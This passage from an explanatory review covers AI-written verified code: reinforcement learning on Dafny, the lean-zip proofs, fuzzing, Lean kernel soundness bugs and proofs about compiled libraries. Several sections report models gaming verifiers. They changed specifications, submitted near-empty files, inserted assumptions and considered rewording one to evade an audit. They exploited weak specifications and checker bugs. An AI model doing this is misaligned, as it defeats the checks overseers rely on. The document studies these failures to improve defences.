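In one episode, the model had to annotate a method that checks whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. It first annotated the counter as never exceeding one, which is false when the value occurs twice. The second submission corrected this, but the model needed two more before Dafny could verify that the loop had covered the whole array. The four submissions scored 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 3, whereas a pass/fail reward would have given the first three zero.

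The last score is so high because a complete proof earns a bonus of 2. An audit subtracts points from submissions that cheat:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete attempt | 0 to 1 |
| Accepted by the verifier, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should have proved | −2 or lower |

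Ma and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model only to write annotations. While the main model learns to write code, the copy rewrites the annotations in each submission, and the system keeps whichever version scores higher.

### How much the training helped

The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that the 35-billion-parameter model solved after different kinds of training.

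| Training | Annotations only | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass/fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

On annotations, the model trained with partial credit solved only two more of the 129 tasks than the one trained with the pass/fail reward. On code and proof together, it solved 28 more of the 124 tasks. Training the model to imitate finished proofs made it worse than not training it at all, probably because a finished proof doesn't show what to do after a failed attempt. The trained models' scores are probably a little high, because the team picked the best version from each run using the same held-out tasks it used for scoring.

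With partial credit, the trained model was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.7%) at writing code and proof, but behind Claude Opus 4.7 (97.6%). It was well behind both at annotations, where Sonnet scored 90.7% and Opus 95.4%. The specialist accounts for part of the trained model's 93.5%, since an otherwise identical run without it reached 88.7%.

On SWE-Proof, the reported score rose from 3.1% to 68.8% for annotations and from 56.3% to 100% for code and proof. These figures need more caution because they don't match the sizes of the held-out sets, which contain 58 annotation tasks and 109 code and proof tasks. No whole number of tasks gives 3.1% of 58 or 56.3% of 109. All four scores would fit a sample of 32 tasks, but the Claude models' scores on the same code tasks, 95.4% and 97.3%, would not, so comparing them with the trained model's 100% may not be fair.

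In the Dafny code run, training also improved the model's first submissions, made before it got any feedback. The share that verified rose from 52.8% in the first quarter of the run to 66.9% in the last. When the first submission failed, the chance of eventually succeeding rose from 38.2% to 53.7%. For Dafny annotations, first submissions got slightly worse, falling from 46.8% to 42.9%, and the model improved by persisting after failures.

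No model below 35 billion parameters solved more than 3.4% of the SWE-Proof annotation tasks, so partial credit couldn't make up for a model that was too weak. Adding a second network to predict rewards, a common technique in reinforcement learning, also failed. The training reward rose but the share of held-out programs that verified fell, because the network learned mainly to predict the large penalties rather than progress on the proof.

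### What the audit caught

Like AxDafny, the audit checks that the model hasn't changed the specification or added commands that bypass the proof, such as `assume`. It caught submissions with both kinds of change. In one episode, the model submitted an almost empty file, which Dafny accepted because there was nothing left to prove. The audit gave this a score of −0.6, and on its next turn the model restored the program and proved it properly.

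Another task was impossible because its specification required a square number in a range that might not contain one. The model identified this problem and used an assumption to get Dafny to accept the program, but the audit lowered the score to −3. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

At the start of training on DafnyBench, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, the rate fell to nearly zero by the end. Some of the early failures were innocent, such as an annotation attempt that replaced a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop. The final rate counts only problems the audit can detect, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that its search for unproved assumptions is limited by its list of forbidden commands.

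### Tan's training runs

Tan's first experiment also rejected programs that changed the specification or skipped a proof in the most obvious ways, but the model found easy rewards in other ways. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B on 618 Dafny tasks adapted from programming problems. A verified program earned a reward of 1, and a program that only compiled earned 0.1. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, so at least 53% of the programs must have verified.

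Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks. One specification was supposed to describe a packing problem but required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another contained a function that already calculated the answer, and the model called it. That program is correct, but it gave the model no practice working out an algorithm. Five tasks are too few to say how much of the gain came from such answers.

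To find better tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the Dafny specifications in the vericoding benchmark. The filter removed tasks that were too easy, gave away the solution or didn't match the English description, leaving 1,149 of 2,334. Training on these was much less successful. The held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. The filter had removed many easy rewards, so more groups probably contained only failures.

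In a third run, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had up to four attempts per task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis compares this with the previous run's 9.7%, but the model, the number of attempts and the scoring had all changed. Part of the gain came from the model learning the answer format. About 70% of its answers were badly formatted at the start, and 1% to 2% at the end.

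Tan's model hardly learned to repair its programs. In a log of 320 held-out episodes, it solved 90 tasks, 87 of them on the first attempt. In the training logs, in more than half of the episodes that began with a failure, the model's edits later became empty or nearly empty. Ma and colleagues' model became much better at recovering from failures, perhaps because each additional obligation it proved raised its score, whereas Tan's reward was the same for every program that compiled but didn't verify.

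### Rewarding stronger specifications

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing code. People can do this, but slowly; the paper cites two computer scientists who took about 220 hours to annotate 50 beginner-level programs. For Re:Form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated 20,000 Dafny programs, and the system kept only those that Dafny could verify. People wrote the prompt templates and spot-checked some of the proofs, but didn't annotate individual programs.

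The models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, first learned Dafny's syntax from 3,000 examples and then trained with reinforcement learning on another 4,500. When the reward depended only on the compiler and the verifier, more specifications passed, but their quality steadily fell. The models left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote others that barely constrained the code.

Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as Claude's. Dafny checks two things:

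- The new precondition allows every input that the reference precondition allows.
- For those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

The method from the last section returns the largest number in a list. If the model's postcondition requires only that no element is larger than the result, it allows 8 for [5, 3, 7]. The reference also requires the result to be in the list, so the model doesn't earn the extra reward. The model can't earn it with an impossible precondition either, because that fails the first check. An impossible postcondition would pass the second check, but the code wouldn't verify.

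The extra reward stopped the decline in quality and only slightly lowered the share of specifications that verified. But Claude wrote the reference specifications, so if one is weak, a weak answer can still earn the full reward. The models sometimes exceeded the reference, but they didn't need to do so to earn the full reward.

### Training compared with search

Tan also tested the alternative of leaving the model unchanged and spending more computation on each task. This part used GPT-5.3 Codex and Lean. The system first tries to prove a theorem directly. If that fails, the model writes a sketch of the proof with several unproved claims, and the system treats each claim as a new theorem, which it can split again. Lean then checks the assembled proof. These are results on 26 tasks that a simpler method had failed to solve:

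| Method | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt with up to five repairs | 12 | $18.85 | $1.57 |
| Recursive search with tools | 17 | $43.51 | $2.56 |
| Recursive search with a model that reviews progress | 18 | $132.69 | $7.37 |

The first five extra solutions cost about $5 each, and the sixth cost $89. On 42 harder tasks from VERINA, the search solved seven, at $43 each. On 30 tasks from a real cryptography library, it solved two for $128, while direct repair solved three for $9. Simply giving the model search and diagnostic tools also made results worse on the 26 tasks, of which the model solved only six.

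The thesis doesn't show whether training or search improved results more per unit of compute, because the two parts used different models, languages and tasks. Their compute use also differs, since a developer trains a model once but runs search on every task.

Ma and colleagues trained their largest model for 110 to 185 steps of about an hour each on 32 GPUs, or roughly 3,500 to 5,900 GPU-hours per run. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a run would cost about $7,000 to $12,000. Search, at $5 per extra solution, would produce 1,400 to 2,400 extra solutions for the same money. Training is therefore more likely to be worth the cost for a developer with thousands of similar tasks, while search is the safer choice for a few hard ones.

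### Does the improvement carry over?

Ma and colleagues trained their largest model only on Dafny, then tested it on three sets of HumanEval tasks that it hadn't trained on. When it wrote both the code and the proof, its score rose from 67.9% to 92.4% in Dafny, from 40.7% to 54.4% in Nagini and from 17.2% to 36.6% in Verus. Its score for Verus annotations rose less, from 9.5% to 13.1%, which could be chance.

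Some of these gains came from learning to use the test environment. Before training, the model submitted nothing on 2% to 13% of tasks, depending on the set, and afterwards it always submitted something. This change can't explain most of the gain in Verus, where the untrained model failed to submit on only 2.2% of the code tasks. The trained model produced more turns that the system couldn't read, 70.4% compared with 51.0%, but its readable programs were correct much more often.

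Re:Form reports smaller gains on harder problems. Yan and colleagues built programs from several functions that call each other, so that a specification has to account for how the functions interact. Their 14-billion-parameter model wrote specifications that passed the verifier for 8.3% of these programs before reinforcement learning and 14.0% after. Claude, which had written the training data, did so for 2.7%.

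The evidence is much weaker for code with no formal specification. Ma and colleagues had their model fix the original SWE-Proof issues by editing the real projects, and graded the fixes with hidden tests. The share of issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. But the model still had to prove a program against a supplied specification at the same time, and passing the hidden tests was part of its reward. The model had also trained on verified code before it scored 59.6%, and there is no score for the original Qwen model to compare with.

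A run without the specialist went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend. A better experiment would test the original model and the verifier-trained model on the same ordinary programming tasks, with no specification and no further training.

### Learning to please the verifier

These experiments support the common objection that this kind of training teaches a model to get programs accepted rather than to write good ones. The best evidence comes from Re:Form, where Yan and colleagues measured acceptance and quality in the same run and quality fell as acceptance rose. Tan's model had also learned to get programs accepted rather than to write good ones, which is why it returned zero for the packing problem.

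The usual reply is that a stricter verifier removes the incentive. It largely did in Re:Form, where the decline stopped once stronger specifications earned more reward. Ma and colleagues' results also fit this reply, because their largest model almost stopped failing the audit. But their pass/fail reward also required an honest proof, so comparing the two rewards can't show how much the model would have cheated without an audit.

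The audit checks only the submitted program, not the model's written reasoning. Ma and colleagues chose this because Baker and colleagues had found that penalising reasoning that reveals cheating teaches models to hide it. A model trained this way may still look for loopholes, as theirs did on the impossible task, but it gets no reward for those the audit recognises.

An audit of this kind can't help when the original specification is too weak. A program that returns zero because the specification allows it hasn't changed the specification or added any assumptions, so it would get the full reward. This could affect the 93.5% on DafnyBench. Tan's filter removed 149 of the 443 DafnyBench tasks it was applied to, about a third, although some were just too easy. Running the trained model's verified programs on hidden tests, as Vempaty and colleagues did with their verified Rust programs, could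 show how many work as intended.

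## A compression library written and proved by AI

Most of the verified programs so far solve short, self-contained exercises. In early 2026, Claude wrote and proved lean-zip, a version of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. Kim Morrison ran the experiment at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and got very little human guidance.

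zlib makes data smaller without losing any of it. Its main algorithm, DEFLATE, first looks for repeated sequences. It could store "banana" as the letters "ban" and an instruction to go back two letters and copy three. It then applies Huffman codes, which use fewer bits for common symbols than for rare ones. The decompressor has to reverse both steps exactly, because one wrong bit can ruin the rest of a file.

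### Four steps from C to Lean

De Moura describes the process in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*:

1. Claude wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean, including DEFLATE.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite.
3. Claude proved theorems about the code.
4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving that it always gives the same results as the readable one.

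The fourth step was still under way when de Moura wrote. He says the second step confirmed that the two libraries behave the same, but tests can show this only for the inputs they include. The conversion took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof, according to *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026).

The fourth step uses a simple program as the specification for a fast one. In *Lean*, a talk from March, De Moura (2026) gives a small example. He wrote three lines of code that apply a function to every item in a tree. He then asked a model for a version that keeps its own list of unfinished work instead of calling itself, and for a proof that both compute the same result. The model wrote 70 lines of code and proof. Anyone who wants to know what the longer version computes can read the three lines instead.

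In lean-zip, a proof like this would also carry the main theorem over to the faster code. If the fast functions always agree with the readable ones, then for any data d that the theorem covers,

fastDecompress(fastCompress(d)) = decompress(compress(d)) = ok(d).

### The main theorem and its size limit

The theorem about the readable version covers all data d and every compression level ℓ:

|d| < 2³⁰ ⟹ decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d).

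In words, if the data is smaller than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes), decompressing the compressed version succeeds and returns the original. Senjak (2018) had already proved a similar result for a DEFLATE implementation in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, and believed it was the first of its kind. The new development in 2026 was that a general-purpose model could do the work in about a week.

The size limit comes from a technique for proving that the code always ends, not from compression itself. Lean requires proof that a function always ends before anyone can reason about it in the usual way, and this can be awkward to show for a complicated loop. Programmers often get around this with "fuel", a counter that drops by one on every step and stops the function with an error at zero. This guarantees that the function ends, but the proof then has to show that the fuel never runs out too early.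 With fuel for 1,000 steps, a decompressor that produced one byte per step could recover a file of at most 1,000 bytes. De Moura says the 1 GiB limit comes from a fuel bound that Claude chose because it was enough to finish the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it.

De Moura was still showing this version of the theorem in a talk on 8 May. By June, slides from Lean (2026) had a different one, in which the caller chooses the largest output m that the decompressor may produce:

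|d| ≤ m ⟹ decompress(compress(d, ℓ), m) = ok(d).

The new theorem has no fixed size limit because m can be any whole number. The cap is also useful because, without it, a tiny malicious file can expand to about a thousand times its size and fill a computer's memory.

### What the theorem doesn't promise

The theorem doesn't guarantee a compression ratio or even that the output is in zlib format. It would still be true if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged. The evidence about the format comes from the test suite and from separate theorems about parts of the code, such as the Huffman codes.

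The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself. DEFLATE allows many encodings of the same data, and another program may use one that lean-zip never produces. The theorem doesn't require an error message for a damaged or malicious file, so the decompressor could return nonsense without violating it.

The proofs don't cover speed or memory use either. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), an engineer's account of a project inspired by lean-zip, describes a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format, that is ten times slower than the standard tool. Lean code can be slow partly because Lean changes an array in place only if nothing else in the program refers to it, and otherwise copies the whole array. A small edit that leaves a second reference can make a program far slower without changing its output, so any theorem about the output stays true.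 Senjak also reported trouble with memory and running time.

### Fuzzing the proved library

In April 2026, the programming-languages researcher Kiran Gopinathan had Claude look for bugs in lean-zip, and described the work in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't assume the code was correct and give up early. Gopinathan also removed the original C library, which the package offered as an alternative, leaving only Lean code to test.

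Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, covering compression, decompression and the handling of ZIP and tar archives. They made 105,823,818 runs. Claude also used sanitisers and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated attacks on known zlib flaws. These were the results:

| Part of the program | Proved? | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Yes | None |
| Archive parser | No | Crashes when a file claims an enormous size |
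| Lean's runtime | No | Can write past the end of reserved memory |

A single number in a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either fault. A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it, and lean-zip's parser requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual size. If the recorded size was several exabytes, the program ran out of memory and crashed. `unzip` checks the recorded size first.

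The runtime is the C++ code that handles memory and files for every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, it reserved n + 24 bytes. If the archive listed a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, just as the countdown function in the first section does below zero. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. Lean's release notes of 14 April 2026 report a fix, which also turns similar overflows elsewhere into crashes.

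The clean result for the compression code is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence about Lean as a programming language than about the theorem, because sanitisers detect misuse of memory and the theorem concerns whether the original data comes back. The archive parser's Lean code didn't misuse memory either, though it had no theorems. By contrast, zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* records that the C version was still getting fixes for out-of-bounds writes in 2026.

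Readers on Hacker News objected to Gopinathan's title because neither fault was in the proved code. One asked whether anyone would blame a test suite for a bug in a file it never covered. Gopinathan replied that people run the whole program, and that someone who loses their bitcoins through a flaw in the runtime won't care where the flaw was. The objectors are right that the faults don't invalidate the proof, but Gopinathan's standard, which covers the whole program, is more useful to someone deciding whether to open a stranger's archive with lean-zip.

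### The trusted base

The faults show the difference between trusting a theorem and trusting a running program. To believe lean-zip's theorem, it's enough to trust Lean's kernel and the basic axioms of its logic. To rely on the program, a user has to trust a longer list of things, known as the trusted base:

- the kernel that checks the proof
- the theorem itself, which has to require what the user wants
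- the compilers that turn Lean into C and C into machine code
- the runtime
- the operating system and the hardware

The overflow Gopinathan found was in the runtime. The archive parser is a simpler case, because it was part of lean-zip and nobody had proved anything about it. Similarly, in 2011 the fuzzer Csmith found bugs in the unproved front end of the C compiler CompCert but none in its proved optimisation passes.

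A compiler can also produce a program that behaves differently from the definition used in its proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position is extremely high, the function's definition in Lean gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Theorems about the function apply to its definition, so a valid theorem could be false of the compiled program.

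Trail of Bits used the mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean has an optional command, `native_decide`, that runs compiled code inside a proof and accepts the result. The team used the definition to prove that the piece was empty and the compiled code to prove that it wasn't, then derived Fermat's theorem from the contradiction. The error was not in Lean's kernel, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof included the extra assumption that `native_decide` adds. The developers have since fixed the function.

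One way to shorten the list is to prove properties of the compiled program directly. A commenter in the Hacker News thread points out that the proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, cover its compiled code, which removes the compiler from its trusted base.

### De Moura's case for proof

De Moura uses lean-zip to argue that verification has to grow as fast as AI-written code. Models write code faster than people can review it, and people stop reading carefully once most of it works. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of review even though one person had written it. An attacker who poisoned a model's training data could also plant flaws designed to get past a known test suite. De Moura proposes proving the code against a specification that defines correct behaviour independently of the model.

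The usual objection to formal verification is that it takes too much labor. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, as of 2009, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of C. lean-zip took a week, which is far less, though the two projects proved very different things.

The Zstandard project offers some independent support. ImperialViolet describes four proved properties of a table the decoder uses, including that reading the next few bits always leads to a valid entry. Several models could write the proofs in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, but they had to rewrite the code that builds the table because its step-by-step style made proofs harder.

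De Moura also wants the checker to be independent of the company that makes the model, because a company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest. He calls for a small, open-source kernel that no single vendor controls, and for other people to write their own versions in different languages. Lean already has several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. De Moura created Lean, so he has an interest here too, but anyone who doubts his kernel can check a proof with someone else's.

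He goes further and concludes that the only remaining barrier to verified software is the quality of the tools around AI, not AI's capability. One library is not enough evidence for that conclusion. As he acknowledges, zlib runs one step at a time and has a clear written standard, which makes it simpler than a database or a distributed system.

### Kleppmann on invented proofs

Martin Kleppmann made a related argument in December 2025, shortly before lean-zip. He thinks language models' tendency to invent things does no harm in a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small and itself verified, so he considers it virtually impossible for an invalid proof to pass. He'd rather have AI-written code with a proof than code written by hand.

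This holds up well for honest mistakes, but less well when a model, or a person using one, is looking for a way to cheat. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. This account comes from the developers' postmortem, as excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

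A week-old copy of nanoda had also wrongly accepted the same file, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's newest version had already fixed. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 therefore recommend updating both checkers. Lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because it had copied that part of the kernel's design.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove a falsehood. Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026 describe two faults in the kernel and one in the runtime. Exploiting the runtime fault required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs, which lean4lean probably would have rejected. Current versions of nanoda and lean4lean, used together, would apparently have caught all four problems, but neither would have done so alone.

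All four needed deliberately constructed input, so a model is very unlikely to trigger one by mistake. The risk is greater when the checker supplies the training reward, because a false proof that passes earns as much reward as a real one. In his March talk, de Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is very good at finding such backdoors. Kleppmann's argument is therefore strongest when the model has no incentive to exploit the checker, or when several up-to-date checkers have to agree.

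A checker also can't reject a bad definition. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer describes using Claude Code in 2025 to translate an old research paper into Lean. Claude corrected many of its own proofs by reading Lean's error messages. Occasionally it got a concept wrong and wrote an incorrect definition, but Lean reported no error. It then repeated the mistake in comments and later relied on them. These mistakes were rare but took so long to fix that the engineer thought doing the work by hand would have been faster.

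More than 60% of the Lean code in that project was definitions rather than theorems, so the checker couldn't verify much of it. Like Tolmach and Klaus, Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, but he thinks that is still progress because writing a specification takes far less time than writing a proof by hand did.

### Do proved parts make a correct whole?

De Moura hopes developers will eventually build whole systems from proved libraries. He says that if each component is proved against a shared specification, the combination is automatically correct. Testing two components separately doesn't guarantee that they will work together, so programmers also test the combination.

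In a Lobsters discussion of *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, one commenter called this a mistake, because two components can each satisfy their own specifications and still interact in a way that breaks a requirement on the whole system. The commenter said such interactions are among the most common ways verified code fails in practice, and cited examples collected by the computer scientist Pamela Zave.

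Compression has caused a well-known failure of this kind. Suppose a website compresses a message and then encrypts it. The compressor returns the original data perfectly, and the encryption hides everything except the message's length. An attacker who can add text to the message adds a guess at part of a secret password that the message also contains. If the guess is right, the compressor finds a repetition and the message gets shorter, so the attacker can work out the password piece by piece from the lengths. The CRIME attack of 2012 on encrypted web traffic worked this way, and proving both components correct would not have prevented it.

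Another commenter replied that de Moura may mean a specification for the whole system, which every component refers to. That would answer the objection if the specification required that the length of a message reveal nothing about the password. Any attempt to prove that this website meets the requirement would then fail, exposing the problem. But someone has to think of the requirement first, because without it every proof would succeed and the password would still leak.

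## Proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries

Claude wrote lean-zip from scratch in Lean, a language designed for proofs. Most of the software that people rely on is already written in languages such as C and C++, and rewriting it all in Lean isn't practical. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that a model can prove properties of existing software without rewriting it. Anthropic reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

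The project covers far more code than lean-zip does, but most of its theorems guarantee less. A typical one is that a program doesn't crash, while lean-zip's main theorem is that decompression returns the original data.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

All 123 libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Each project supplies fuzz harnesses, which are short functions that receive bytes from the fuzzer and pass them to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, use the example of a small library that reads data from a stream. A harness for such a library might look like this:

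```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *bytes, size_t count) {
    uint8_t out[64];
    stream *s = stream_open(bytes, count);
    if (s == NULL) return 0;
    stream_read(s, out, 64);
    stream_close(s);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer runs this function repeatedly but can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ inputs of eight bytes alone, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

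Anthropic and Theorem keep the harness but replace the fuzzer's sample with every input smaller than 64 MB. For a compiled program P, the theorem has roughly this form, for all data d and all environments e:

|d| < 64 MB ⟹ run(P, d, e) ends normally.

An environment is one possible memory layout and one possible series of responses from the operating system. A program that ends normally doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion, a check that programmers write into the code. It also doesn't run forever, so the countdown function from the first section would not qualify.

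Software generates the whole theorem from the compiled harness, so Claude can't choose a weak specification that is easy to prove, as models did in some of the Dafny and Verus experiments. The library's own developers wrote the harness for fuzzing. The 64 MB limit is a setting, but raising it means regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

### Why the proof is about machine code

The system compiles the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple set of instructions. The theorem is about the compiled instructions, not the C code. It relies on a mathematical model of what a RISC-V processor does with each instruction and how Linux responds to the program's requests.

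Proving properties of the compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted base. It also removes any runtime code, because the proof covers that code too. Gopinathan found the overflow that affected lean-zip in runtime code. The approach also works for any language that compiles to RISC-V instructions, and it avoids the many cases where the C standard doesn't define what a faulty program does.

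A theorem that machine code never crashes does not rule out all memory errors. If a C program reads one byte past the end of an array, for example, the processor usually returns whatever is stored there, and the program doesn't crash. The system therefore compiles C and C++ code with sanitisers, which turn most memory errors into crashes, so the theorem rules those errors out too.

Sanitisers can miss a bad access that lands inside another array the program is allowed to use. Proving the theorem for every memory layout should help with this, because the same access would land somewhere else in a different layout.

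Users also normally run programs built without sanitisers. Lim and colleagues mention that the proofs also show that different builds of a program behave equivalently, which presumably covers the difference between builds with and without sanitisers.

### When the proof gets stuck

Claude then works through a loop:

1. It tries to prove the theorem in Rocq.
2. If it can't prove a step, it works out whether the proof lacks a fact or the program has a bug.
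3. If the proof lacks a fact, Claude proves that fact and carries on.
4. If the program has a bug, Claude patches the library. The system compiles it again and generates a new theorem, and Claude proves the theorem for the patched program.

The second step is often the difficult one, as it is with Dafny. The function below has the same bug as the one in Lim and colleagues' example. It should copy the next part of a stream into an array that the caller supplies:

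```c
size_t stream_read(stream *s, uint8_t *out, size_t want) {
    if (s->pos >= s->total) return 0;
    if (want > s->total) want = s->total;
    memcpy(out, s->bytes + s->pos, want);
    s->pos += want;
    return want;
}
```

Here `total` is the length of the stream in bytes and `pos` is the number of bytes the program has already read. To prove that `memcpy` stays inside the stream, Claude has to show that `want` is at most `total - pos`, the number of bytes left. The line before guarantees only that `want` is at most `total`, so Claude can't complete the proof.

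The harness above reads once from a new stream, so `pos` is always 0 when the copy happens, and the two limits are the same. Claude only has to add that fact to the proof.

Now suppose the harness read twice, 40 bytes at a time, from a 64-byte stream. Only 24 bytes are left for the second read, but the function copies 40, so the last 16 come from beyond the end of the stream and no proof could succeed. Claude could confirm the bug by running the program on such an input and checking that the sanitiser stops it. The fix is to compare `want` with `total - pos` instead of `total`.

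Letting the model patch the program also makes it easy to cheat, because a program that exits immediately never crashes. According to Lim and colleagues, the system penalises patches and gives extra credit when Claude proves which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for an audit. For the fix above, Claude could prove that the patch changes nothing unless a caller requests more bytes than remain in a partly read stream.

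The final theorem is about the patched library, so anyone who downloads the original still has the bug until its maintainers accept a fix. Like the automatic checks in the AI Cyber Challenge study, the theorem also can't show that the patch is right. A proof of which inputs a patch affects shows that any damage is limited to those inputs, but the program could still give the wrong output for them.

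### The bugs and the size of the proofs

The project covered 239 entry points (harness functions of the kind shown above) and found hundreds of bugs, which is a lot for libraries that Google's fuzzers test continuously. One was CVE-2026-56132, a flaw in the XML library libexpat. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, lists it among the flaws that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

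Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers mostly use much smaller inputs, because shorter runs let them try more inputs. Suppose a program reserves 100 bytes of memory for every byte of input and calculates the total as a 32-bit number. An input of 42,949,673 bytes needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, which wraps around to 4, so the program reserves four bytes and then writes far past the end of them. A fuzzer that only tries inputs up to one megabyte would never trigger this bug, but a proof for every input below 64 MB has to cover that case.

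The proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq in total. The proof for one entry point in cJSON, a library that reads the JSON data format, has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with about 23 for the hand-verified seL4 kernel.

The comparison overstates how wasteful the cJSON proof is, because the compiled program also contains parts of the C standard library, start-up code and the sanitisers' checks, and the proof must cover all the code that runs. OpenNET reports that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

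By that measure, other proofs about machine code are longer. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. Its kernel compiles to 8,725 instructions, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 183 lines per instruction. An operating system is harder to reason about, partly because several processors can change the same memory at once.

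The Rocq kernel checks these proofs, so nobody has to read them, but generating them with a language model costs money. Lim and colleagues list the token cost as one of the main things to reduce. They also suggest reusing proofs of shared code. Many of the 239 programs contain the same C library functions, so proving those functions once could save a lot of work.

Keeping the proofs up to date could take more work than writing them. Each proof is about an exact sequence of instructions, which a new compiler version can change even if the C code stays the same. A maintainer who releases an update every month would need to know how much of the old proof still works after a typical change.

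### An interpreter with seven planted bugs

People wrote most of the code in these libraries, but the project also included an experiment on code written by a model. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, and the team used Verus to prove that the interpreter behaves as the Python language requires.

Python's developers define the language in an English manual and a standard interpreter called CPython, so a proof first needs a formal description of the rules. One rule might be that `//` divides and rounds down, which makes `-7 // 2` equal to −4. Rust's division rounds towards zero and gives −3. An interpreter that used Rust's division would be right whenever both numbers were positive, but Verus would reject it because the rule also covers negative numbers.

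To compare proof with testing, the team planted seven bugs in the interpreter. Random testing missed five of them, and the proof missed none.

The team knew how many bugs it was looking for, so it could tell how many each method missed. When a tool finds 200 bugs in ordinary software, nobody knows whether it missed two more or 2,000. The team also tested both methods on the same bugs in the same program, so their results can be compared directly.

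The arithmetic of retrying also shows how easily random tests can miss a bug. With 1.7 million random programs, a bug that affects one program in a million escapes 18% of the time, and one that affects one in ten million escapes 84% of the time. Bugs can easily be this rare. If a bug needs three language features together, and each appears independently in one program in a thousand, it affects one program in a billion. A verifier checks the faulty operation directly, regardless of how rarely programs use it.

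Seven bugs is a small sample, and planted bugs are easier for a proof to catch than some real ones. Because Verus is designed to be sound, the experiment mainly tests whether the specification covers enough of Python. It covered all seven behaviours that the bugs changed, which is encouraging. Several of the bugs would probably have passed a specification that required only that the interpreter never crash.

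But these seven bugs can't show how often a model would make the same mistake in both the code and the specification, because planting a bug changes only the code.

They also can't show how often the proof would fail for a correct program. Someone could measure that by making harmless changes to the interpreter, such as rewriting a loop in a different style, and counting how many break the proof.

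Testing against CPython can help catch shared misunderstandings. OpenNET reports that the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on the new interpreter and CPython, and that the results matched in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 programs where they differed. Since the new interpreter provably follows its specification, a difference usually means that the specification doesn't match CPython. OpenNET adds that the differences were known edge cases. Random testing was therefore still useful after the proof was finished, because it could check the specification against the real language.

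### Proving that the output is right

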